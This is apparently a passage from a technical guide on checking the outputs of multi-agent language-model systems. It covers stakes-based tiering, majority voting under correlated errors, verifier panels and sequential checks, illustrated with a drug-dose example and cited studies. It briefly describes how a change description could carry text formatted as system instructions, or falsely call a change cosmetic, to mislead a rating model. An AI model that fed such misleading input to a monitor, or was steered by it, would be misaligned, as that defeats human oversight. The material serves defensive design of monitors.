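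Designers may prefer to have a language model rate the stakes because, unlike a line count, it can take into account what an output means. But if the agent that wrote a claim also rates it, the same misconception can make both the claim and the rating wrong. For example, an agent that has mistaken the maximum dose for a typical one may well rate the figure as routine. GitLab warns that a reviewer who shares the author's assumptions tends to miss the same problems, and recommends using a separate model, or at least a separate session without access to the author's reasoning. This advice also applies to rating stakes.

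A model rating a change may also believe a description that falsely calls the change cosmetic. Cloudflare's sorting rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use the description. The coordinator does read it, so an engineer could try to insert text formatted like the system's own instructions. Cloudflare removes the tags that would make this possible, but that doesn't protect against a false description in plain English.

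Even a fairly accurate sorter can cost more than it saves. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 20 have stakes like the dose and 980 have stakes like the approval year. With the five-cent verifier from the previous section, checking a dose gains about $200 and checking a year loses 6.5 cents. A perfect sorter would send only the doses to the verifier, saving about $64 compared with checking everything. Each dose a sorter missed would add an expected loss of about $200. Even if it costs nothing to run, a sorter therefore saves money only if it misses fewer than about 1.6 percent of the doses.

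The result reverses for an expensive check. Having a person check all 980 minor claims at $20 each would waste about $19,600, while missing one dose would forgo about $180. Even a sorter that missed half of the doses would be far better than having a person check everything. So it makes sense to run cheap checks on every output and use the tiers to decide which outputs get the expensive ones. GitLab similarly recommends automatic checks of formatting, types and policy as early as possible, which leaves people and agents free for problems that need judgment.

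### Protecting against a wrong tier

The simplest protection is a fixed rule for named categories. The clinic could require the fullest check for every dose, every drug interaction and every warning about who must not take the drug, regardless of how a model rates the claim. Cloudflare's rule for security-sensitive files works this way. The filter that removes machine-generated files before a change reaches the agents has a similar rule. It keeps database migrations, which alter how a database stores its data, even when they are labeled "generated".

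A fixed list covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Cloudflare's filter also removes lock files, which record the exact versions of outside code that a program uses. If a change to a lock file brought in a harmful version, none of the agents would see the change, and the company would depend on another check to catch it.

A model can fill some of these gaps if it is allowed to raise a tier but not lower it. The system then uses the higher of the two tiers set by the fixed rules and the model. A misleading description might stop the model from raising the tier, but the minimum from the rules would still apply. But a model that raises tiers too readily may assign nearly everything to the highest one, and the tiers would then save little verification effort. There also needs to be a way to lower the tier for urgent work. Cloudflare's bypass seems a reasonable compromise, because only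 a person can use it and every use is recorded.

Neither measure shows how often the sorting is wrong. A team can estimate this by giving the fullest check to a random sample of outputs from the lowest tier. For Cloudflare, auditing 1 percent of trivial runs would mean about 245 full reviews a month, at an extra cost of at most about $360. If none of them turned up a serious bug, the company could be 95 percent confident that a full review would find one in fewer than about 1.2 percent of trivial runs. That limit still allows for about 300 such runs a month, so an audit of this size can expose a badly placed threshold but can't rule out a rare disaster.

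The audit would also miss any bug that the full review misses. A team can partly make up for this by tracing each later failure to the change that caused it and recording that change's tier. Over time, these records would provide the measure of missed bugs that Cloudflare's figures lack.

### Sorting the three claims

Claim A, the approval year, belongs in the lowest tier. An error would do little harm, anyone could correct it in a minute, and no other part of the report depends on the year. The team might still run a free automatic lookup. If another agent later uses the year for something that matters, such as the supply contract, the system should sort the claim again.

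Claim B, the maximum dose, belongs in the highest tier. An error could injure patients permanently, affect many of them, and go unnoticed until someone is hurt. Both the draft and the summary depend on the figure. Because the claim is only a number and a unit, a rule based on length would put it in the same tier as the approval year. A fixed rule that puts every dose in the highest tier avoids this without any judgment by a model.

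Claim C, the recommendation for patients with mild cases, also belongs in the highest tier. It could affect more patients than the dose does, and an error would be harder to notice because many mild cases improve with or without treatment. But the tier determines only how much effort to spend checking C. No record can confirm C the way the prescribing information can confirm B, so someone with medical responsibility still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk.

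## Accepting an answer because several agents agree

Sorting outputs into tiers leaves many in the lower ones, where most errors would do too little harm to justify a person's time. For these, accepting an answer when several agents agree costs less than human review. Whether agreement is also enough to accept a high-stakes claim depends mostly on how often agents make the same mistake.

### From separate attempts to a verdict

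Several agents answer a question without access to one another's work. A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group meets a size threshold, the system accepts that group's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to a stronger check.

With nine agents, a simple majority requires five matching answers, a supermajority might require seven, and unanimity requires all nine. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but escalates more right ones. The agents have to answer separately, because if they discuss the question first, they may agree only because they persuaded one another. A later section covers agreement reached by discussion.

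In language models, the method goes back to self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. One model solves a problem several times, writing out its reasoning, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program then takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), using 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Newer models have less to gain on these problems. In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) took the most common of three answers from Llama 3.1 70B, and accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 91 to 92 percent.

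Voting can help even a model that is usually wrong. If 30 percent of its attempts give the right number and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, the right number gets the most votes. A system that accepts only answers with more than half the votes would escalate this question. That is probably wise, since nobody can tell from the votes alone that the leading answer is right.

### When two answers count as the same

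Matching answers is easy when agents choose from a list and hard when they write prose. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats multiple-choice answers as the same if they select the same option, and mathematical answers as the same if they are mathematically equivalent, regardless of the reasoning behind them. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) explains that two correct solutions reach the same result by different steps, so comparing whole solutions would count attempts that agree as different.

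Open-ended answers have no such simple test. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that ordinary self-consistency works only when a program can easily extract the answers and put them in a standard form. Otherwise, a designer can use another model to match the answers. In *Propaganda AI* (2025), two answers count as the same only if GPT-4o-mini judges that each implies the other. "At most 40 mg a day" implies "at most 40 mg a day for adults under 65", but the second doesn't imply the first, so this test would treat them as different answers.

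*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) instead converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats clusters of nearby embeddings as votes. This takes less compute than comparing every pair of answers with a language model, but it seems risky for doses. "At most 40 mg a day" and "at most 400 mg a day" are nearly identical sentences, so a general-purpose embedding model may well place them close together.

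*Calibrated?* (2026), which clusters answers to medical questions, acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the wording and the level of detail. The model is instructed to group answers that recommend the same drug class but to separate answers that recommend different drugs, and these rules conflict when two answers recommend different drugs from the same class.

If matching is too loose, the system treats different answers as the same, which leads to false accepts, and if it is too strict, the system escalates answers that agree. When the answer is a dose, a team can avoid most of these errors by requiring each agent to fill in separate fields for the amount, unit, period and patient group.

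### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for voting dates from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which voters choose between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

Suppose nine independent voters each err 20 percent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least five of them err, which has probability

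Σ C(9, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters err. Exactly five err 1.65 percent of the time, exactly six 0.28 percent, and seven or more 0.03 percent. The total is 1.96 percent, about a tenth of one voter's error rate. Three such voters would produce a wrong majority 10.4 percent of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse: when each voter is more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter errs 60 percent of the time, a majority of nine is wrong 73 percent of the time. This limits self-consistency, because a model that is right on most questions can still produce the same wrong answer most often on some of them. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of random errors, but on those questions it makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

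### How shared errors reduce the value of a vote

Errors are correlated when agents are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If two agents each err 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions. The error correlation ρ measures how far the real figure departs from this. For two agents with the same error rate e,

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

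If both agents are wrong on the same 7.2 percent of questions, ρ is (0.072 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.2. Zero means the errors are uncorrelated, and one means the two agents are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Correlation makes the average of several votes less stable. With n independent votes, its variance is e(1 − e)/n. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that an average correlation of ρ multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of votes by the same factor gives the effective number of votes:

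n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, nine votes carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. As the number of agents grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so no number of agents with this correlation can provide more information than five independent votes.

Suppose, for example, that on a fifth of questions all nine agents copy their answer from the same source, which is right 80 percent of the time. On the other questions they answer independently, again with 80 percent accuracy. The correlation between any two agents is then 0.2. The table shows the effect on the thresholds by comparing these nine agents with nine fully independent ones on questions with two possible answers.

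| Threshold | Accepted, independent | Wrong among accepted, independent | Accepted, shared source | Wrong among accepted, shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 100% | 1.96% | 100% | 5.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.04% | 79% | 5.1% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.0004% | 31% | 13.0% |

The shared source is wrong on 40 of the 1,000 questions, and all 40 errors pass every threshold. Moving from a majority to unanimity prevents only about 16 false accepts and escalates 693 questions. Unanimous answers are also less reliable than majority answers here, because the agents copied one source for about two-thirds of them. Real agents are less extreme, but Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence when agents' votes are more correlated on bad items than on good ones.

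The effective number of votes doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right. The nine agents in the example count as 3.5 effective votes, but their majority is wrong about as often as the majority of five independent agents.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on overlapping text, so many models can learn a misconception that is common in that text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for those shared features.

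Shared evidence can have the same effect on models that otherwise have little in common. If five agents built on different models all read an outdated edition of the prescribing information, they will probably all report the outdated dose. Yu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed how much damage a false fact does when every agent receives it. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording where each piece of evidence came from, which can help explain why several workers made the same mistake. A system could also use this record to count five answers taken from one page as a single vote.

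### Ten judges worth three and a half

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlation among models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and they compared its choice with a trusted label. They created ten judges by pairing each of five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with two styles of prompt. In one style the model picked a response directly, and in the other it scored both from 1 to 5.

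On the 1,133 pairs that all ten judged, the average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On two other datasets, they were equivalent to 3.4 and 2.9. Part of the correlation arose because some pairs were hard for all the judges, and adjusting for difficulty reduced it to 0.11. The adjustment helps explain the errors but gives a user little reassurance, because a wrong answer that every judge accepts does the same harm whether or not the question was hard.

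The obvious ways of making the judges more diverse mostly failed:

- **Prompt style.** Judges with different prompt styles had an average correlation of 0.205, compared with 0.206 for judges with the same style.
- **Model family.** Judges from different families were more correlated than judges from the same family, at 0.214 against 0.136. On a second dataset the same-family judges were more correlated, as one would expect, but the ten judges together were still worth only 3.4.
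- **Training seed.** Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, well above the average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second one raised the effective number by just 0.11.

The comparison of families is weak evidence, because there were only five same-family pairs, each consisting of one model under both prompt styles. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives some support to the result for prompts. It describes trying to make errors in competition mathematics less correlated by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, and concludes that this doesn't work.

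Better models had even more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. A mixed group of six frontier judges and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right only 91.5 percent of the time. Adding weaker models can therefore increase independence without improving the answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The next section covers such panels.

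Repeating one model adds even less. Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They assumed that a hidden score lies behind each vote and estimated the correlation between these scores, which is usually higher than ρ. Across repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs produced almost no benefit. Between open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. Under their formula, if voters were right 80 percent of the time and the hidden scores of every pair had a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of voters would produce a wrong majority about 14 percent of the time.

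The threshold still matters, because a false accept and a false reject rarely do equal harm. When Li and Hai set thresholds according to the harm of each error instead of always using a majority, the average loss fell by 13 percent. Also modelling the correlations reduced it by only another 3 percent of the original loss. A team with some labelled examples should therefore probably adjust its threshold to the harm each error would do before it builds an elaborate model of shared errors.

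### Fifteen models and Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, or about 19 fewer correct answers. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote often failed to select that model's answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

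Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is right for a team that already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 0.75, so voting would help a team that had to choose a model without knowing how well each one performs.

Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably lowered the result, but shared errors mattered more. If models with these scores had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The models had no internet access, so they can't have copied their mistakes from a shared search result. Some shared failures came from the test itself. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models never received, and one had an option that contradicted itself.

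### Agreement as a first filter

Agents can agree because they share the same errors, so agreement is a poor final check on claims where a mistake would have serious consequences. It can still identify easy questions with little computation, and Liu and colleagues built a system around this idea. Two different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, first answer separately. If their answers match, the system accepts the answer and stops. If not, the models criticise each other's reasoning for up to three further rounds, and if they still disagree, five more agents vote.

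The table gives the results on 1,474 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Where the process ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models agreed at once | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| They agreed after debate | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| The additional agents voted | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |
| All questions | 100% | 86.3% | 1,977 |

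Agreement separated easy questions from hard ones quite well. Stopping early also halved token use. When Liu and colleagues turned off early stopping, the system used 3,951 tokens per question, and its accuracy was 86.4 percent, practically the same as before. The two models needed to be different. With copies of one model, accuracy fell to 82.8 percent and token use rose slightly. This fits Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model make nearly identical errors.

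However, about 93 of the answers accepted at the first stage, or 7.8 percent, were wrong. These made up nearly half of the errors in the system's final answers, and the later stages could not correct them. In the single-model tests, each model was right about 77 percent of the time. If two models with that accuracy had erred independently, about 97 percent of their matching answers would have been right, instead of 92 percent. The models are older and the test is public, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

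### When agreement is enough for claims A and B

Whether to accept an agreed answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much an error would cost, and how much the next check costs. Suppose two agents each get 5 percent of the drug report's claims wrong and always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The table shows the expected loss after they agree, using the earlier stakes of $2 for claim A (the approval year) and $5,000 for claim B (the maximum dose). The last column assumes that a person charges $20 for the check and never makes a mistake.

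| Error correlation | Agreed answers that are wrong | Loss remaining on A | Loss remaining on B | Stakes above which a person is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28% | $0.006 | $14 | $7,240 |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | $0.03 | $65 | $1,540 |
| 0.56 | 3.0% | $0.06 | $152 | $660 |

The nonzero correlations are close to those Hossain and colleagues measured for small open judges and for the three frontier judges. Agents that look up drug facts may have different correlations, so a team would need to estimate its own.

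For claim A, agreement is enough at any of these correlations, because at most six cents of expected loss remains. At a correlation of 0.2, a second attempt prevents 7.6 cents of expected losses and causes 3.8 cents' worth of false alarms, assuming as before that each false alarm costs a dollar. The second attempt is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 3.8 cents. A single model call in the *HALLMARK* comparison cost at most half a cent per reference, so a short second attempt would probably be under that limit.

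Assuming independent errors would lead the team to the wrong decision on claim B. If errors were independent, the remaining expected loss would be $14, less than the $20 cost of having a person check the claim. At a correlation of 0.2, the remaining expected loss is $65, so the person is worth paying. If a program could instead check a claim against an authoritative record for five cents without error, agreement would be enough only for stakes below about $4.

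Comparing agents' answers can still reveal an error in the dose. If two agents report different maximum doses, at least one of them is wrong, and finding this out takes only a second attempt. Even when the doses match, a verifier has to check them against the current prescribing information, because both agents may have read the same outdated page.

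## Panels of verifier models for costly claims

Agreement between agents leaves too much risk of error in the maximum dose (claim B), so a team needs verifiers that check the dose itself. The members of a verifier panel judge an existing answer instead of each answering the question afresh, so a designer can give them different jobs and different evidence. For the dose, one verifier could compare the number with the prescribing information, a second could check which patients it applies to, and a third could check that the document is the current edition.

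In much of the research on panels, language models grade other models' answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed using several smaller models from different developers instead of one large judge. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, these juries beat single large judges on six datasets, but the comparison was with the average individual judge, so it doesn't show that a panel beats its best member.

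Other panels divide the work by aspect. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) as a method that combines yes-or-no verdicts from verifiers that each judge one aspect of an answer. A majority rule makes sense only when the members judge the same thing. If only one verifier has compared the number with the prescribing information, the other two shouldn't be able to outvote it, because they checked something else.

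### How the combination rule changes the errors

Suppose three verifiers each judge the whole claim and err independently. As before, each catches 80 percent of wrong claims and rejects 10 percent of right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong. The last two columns give the total loss if accepting a wrong claim always cost $5,000, as with the dose, or $2, as with the approval year, and each false reject cost $1.

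| Rule | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Loss if all are doses | Loss if all are approval years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection blocks the claim | 0.4 | 257 | $2,257 | $258 |
| The majority decides | 5.2 | 27 | $26,027 | $37 |
| One acceptance is enough | 24.4 | 1 | $122,001 | $50 |

If any objection blocks a claim, the panel accepts only the claims that every verifier accepts. For doses, this strict rule is far better than a majority, even though it rejects more than a quarter of the correct claims. It stays better unless wrongly rejecting a correct claim costs more than about $104. For approval years, the majority rule loses the least, but the panel isn't worth running, because at five cents per verdict it would cost $150, while the unchecked errors would cost only $100.

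A weighted vote gives more influence to better verifiers. Before any check, the odds that a claim is right are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. Each of these verifiers accepts 90 percent of right claims and 20 percent of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. A rejection divides them by 8, because the verifier rejects 80 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of right ones. Two acceptances and one rejection leave the odds at about 48 to 1, or a 2 percent chance that the claim is wrong. This exceeds the 0.4 percent limit calculated earlier for a $20 human review, so a single objection sends the dose to a person.

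A more accurate verifier would have larger multipliers, so its verdict could outweigh a weaker verifier's. But the calculation requires an estimate of each verifier's error rates, and it still assumes that the verifiers err independently.

### Three rules applied to the same outputs

*TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. The system translates mathematical problems from English into Lean, a formal language, and then searches for proofs. Lean's checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the English one. One failed translation used Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, in which 2 − 3 equals 0, for an expression that should be able to go below zero, so even a correct proof would prove the wrong statement.

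A panel of language models judged whether each proved statement matched the original problem. The panel came from a pool of seven models, excluding the one that had produced the statement. On a set of 2,000 problems, the system found proofs for 289 statements, and the results varied widely depending on which of three rules was applied to the panel's verdicts.

| Rule | Statements accepted | Share of the 289 |
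|---|---|---|
| Lenient: at least one verifier accepts | 284 | 98% |
| Majority: at least half accept | 252 | 87% |
| Strict: all accept | 124 | 43% |

In 128 cases, at least half of the verifiers accepted a statement and at least one objected. Tao and Xu had no ground truth for these cases, so nobody knows how many of the objections were right. A team in this position could have an expert label a sample of the disputed statements. If most objections were right, the strict rule would be worth its extra rejections.

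The choice of rule also changed how the systems ranked. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the majority accepted 16 statements from the version built on Qwen-Max and 13 from the one built on DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. Under the strict rule, the DeepSeek version had 8 statements accepted and the Qwen-Max version had 4.

One member can have a large effect on a strict panel. Most pairs of verifiers agreed on more than 75 percent of the statements, but GPT-5.2 agreed with the others on only 54 to 72 percent. Tao and Xu treat this as a reason to prefer majority voting, which limits the influence of any one model's habits. That may be a good reason, but the agreement rates don't show whether GPT-5.2 was careless or the only careful verifier.

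Excluding the author from the panel also gives limited protection against shared errors. Gemini-3-Flash produced the statements in the large test, and the panel apparently still included Gemini-3-Pro. These two models agreed on 90 percent of statements, more than any other pair.

### Proposing an error before judging it

Rejecting a correct output does little harm in the case of the dose, but it is more harmful where correct outputs are rare. If only one in twenty attempted proofs of an open problem is valid, rejecting a valid one may discard the discovery the search was meant to find. But if the verifier accepts too many proofs, experts must read many bad ones. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

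With v as the share of valid solutions, the number that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − v)(1 − d) / (v(1 − f))

where d is the share of invalid solutions that the verifier catches and f the share of valid ones it rejects. If 5 percent of solutions are valid and f is 5 percent, a verifier that catches 38 percent of the invalid ones leaves experts with about 13 solutions to read for each valid one. If it catches 70 percent, they read about 7.

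Their method, called OSVerify, divides checking into two tasks. In the first, a model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and quarter, with the complete text still available. This search produces many false alarms. In the second, a model receives the solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this judgment 16 times for each proposed error. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold.

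Nie and colleagues compared this with the simpler approach of asking a model 16 times whether the whole solution is valid. The table shows how many invalid solutions each rule caught when it could reject at most 5 percent of valid ones. All verdicts came from the open model gpt-oss-120b. Putnam100 contains university competition problems, Hard2Verify contains solutions that mathematicians annotated step by step, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

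| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any of 16 verdicts is negative | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Reject only if all 16 are negative | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Reject if enough of the 16 are negative | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Propose errors, then validate each | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

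The first row shows zeros because its rule rejected more than 5 percent of the valid solutions, so Nie and colleagues replaced it with one that accepts everything. The zeros don't mean that the original rule caught nothing. The any-objection rule, the best choice for the dose, was useless here because the model objected to valid proofs so often. OSVerify also lets one objection block a solution, but only after the objection passes its own check.

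The advantage held when the methods used similar amounts of computation. On Putnam100, with each method using about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting caught 41 percent of invalid solutions, OSVerify caught 86 percent, and OSVerify with the trained validator caught 95 percent. Voting gained little after the first few dozen verdicts, because repetition doesn't help if the model tends to accept a solution's error.

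The percentages are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each rejection threshold on the same solutions they used to measure performance. Voting had the same advantage, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The researchers also used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. The gap may be smaller with stronger models.

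The researchers also applied the method to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, using stronger commercial models. It found errors in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions held after revision. In another mathematics manuscript, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that the method can find errors that ordinary review misses, but not how many errors it missed.

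The same division of labour could help with the dose. One model might propose that the figure does not account for a lower maximum for patients with kidney disease, and a second could check that point in the prescribing information. Checking one point is easier than judging whether the whole dosing statement is right.

### Checks in series

A team can also run its verifiers one after another and stop at the first rejection. This accepts the same claims as a panel in which one objection is enough to reject a claim, but later verifiers don't have to read claims that earlier ones rejected. With the error rates used above, it needs about 12 percent fewer verdicts.

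*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows how to combine independent checks. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is right by the verifier's acceptance rate for right claims divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This ratio is the factor of 4.5 from the weighted vote. For the dose, the odds start at 19 to 1 and rise to about 86, 385 and 1,731 to 1 after one, two and three acceptances. About 0.06 percent of the claims that pass all three checks are wrong.

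The odds that an answer is correct grow exponentially with the number of acceptances, so a few checks can greatly reduce the error rate. In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55 percent of the time and each acceptance multiplies the odds by four. Five acceptances reduce the error rate below 0.1 percent, while majority voting would need about 1,400 independent attempts.

This rapid improvement depends on the verifiers making independent errors. Suppose instead that every verifier misses the same tenth of wrong doses, perhaps because they all use the same outdated page, but each still catches 80 percent of wrong doses overall. Testing the verifiers one at a time would not reveal the difference. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong.

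| Checks passed | Right claims rejected | Wrong claims accepted, independent errors | Share of accepted claims that are wrong | Wrong claims accepted, shared blind spot | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 10 | 1.2% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 181 | 2 | 0.26% | 5.6 | 0.72% |
| 3 | 257 | 0.4 | 0.06% | 5.1 | 0.73% |
| 5 | 389 | 0.02 | 0.003% | 5.0 | 0.88% |

After three checks, the accepted claims are more than ten times as likely to be wrong as they would be if the verifiers' errors were independent. The blind spot raises the expected loss remaining on an accepted dose from about $2.90 to about $36, so the team should pay for a $20 human review that wouldn't be worthwhile with independent errors.

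With the blind spot, checks after the second also make the accepted claims slightly less reliable, because five wrong doses pass every time while each new check rejects another tenth of the remaining right ones. After ten checks, about 1.5 percent of the accepted claims would be wrong. The third check is still worth about $3 per claim, because it stops a few more wrong doses and false rejects are cheap. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, gave $10.

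*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends Aksu's model to cover such cases by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing the verifier. Early checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, so those that reach later checks are mostly ones the verifier tends to miss. Each further acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than the one before.

In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong at the start. The verifier never rejects a right answer but accepts 30 percent of wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two of its verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24 percent of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7 percent are wrong, about 20 times the share. After ten checks, the figures are 0.0006 percent and 1.8 percent, which differ by a factor of about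 3,000.

When verifiers also reject right answers, adding more checks can eventually lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In another example, verifiers accept an average of 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and some right answers are much more likely to pass than others. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 50 percent to 79 percent after five checks, then falls to 62 percent after twenty. These examples use simulated data, so they show how large the effect could be but don't measure it in any real system.

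A team can look for a shared blind spot by giving its verifiers each output known to be wrong twice. Out of 100 wrong doses, two independent checks that each catch 80 percent would both accept about 4, compared with about 11 in the blind-spot example. Han recommends using mistakes that the team's own agents made, since a verifier may be good at catching planted errors but poor at catching those the agents make.

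Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation, but not to show whether there are errors the verifier can never catch. Han simulated one group of errors that the verifier missed every time and another that it missed 97 percent of the time. With five verdicts on each error, the two cases looked almost the same, and it took 50 to separate them clearly. The difference matters in a long series of checks, which eventually catches errors the verifier misses 97 percent of the time but never catches those it always misses.

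### How independent real panels are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In three of its four tests, the models judged how short texts relate to each other, for example whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Each of these tests had 1,000 items, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two responses.

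The table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of its best member and with an estimate of how accurate the majority would have been if the models had erred independently.

| Test | Best single model | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
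| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The best single model matched or beat the panel on every test except MNLI, where the panel led by 0.2 points. As in the test on Colombian law, this matters only to a team that knows which model is best. Such a team could have saved the cost of running the other eight verifiers.

Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they seemed. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. Requiring unanimity can't catch these errors, because all the models give the same wrong label.

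Changing the panel or the way it voted made little difference. Two methods, giving more accurate models more weight and using a standard statistical method to estimate each voter's reliability, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and one whose members erred independently. A method that also used correlations between the models' errors closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Asking each model to reason step by step raised the average error correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

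Many of the items were ambiguous, and the correct label was sometimes only the most popular human answer. This could make the models' errors look more similar than they would on clear-cut facts. But even on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Most of the models are also at least a generation old, though the previous section's results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, since three frontier judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

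*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a verifier that works differently also makes different mistakes. It compared two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The comparison used 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. Each judgment was about whether, or how well, an output met one criterion, such as whether a chemistry answer contained a required point.

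The decision models were often good substitutes for the language models. When the language models judged one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. Decider was ahead in 8 and behind in 5. The language models cost at least 16 times as much in every test.

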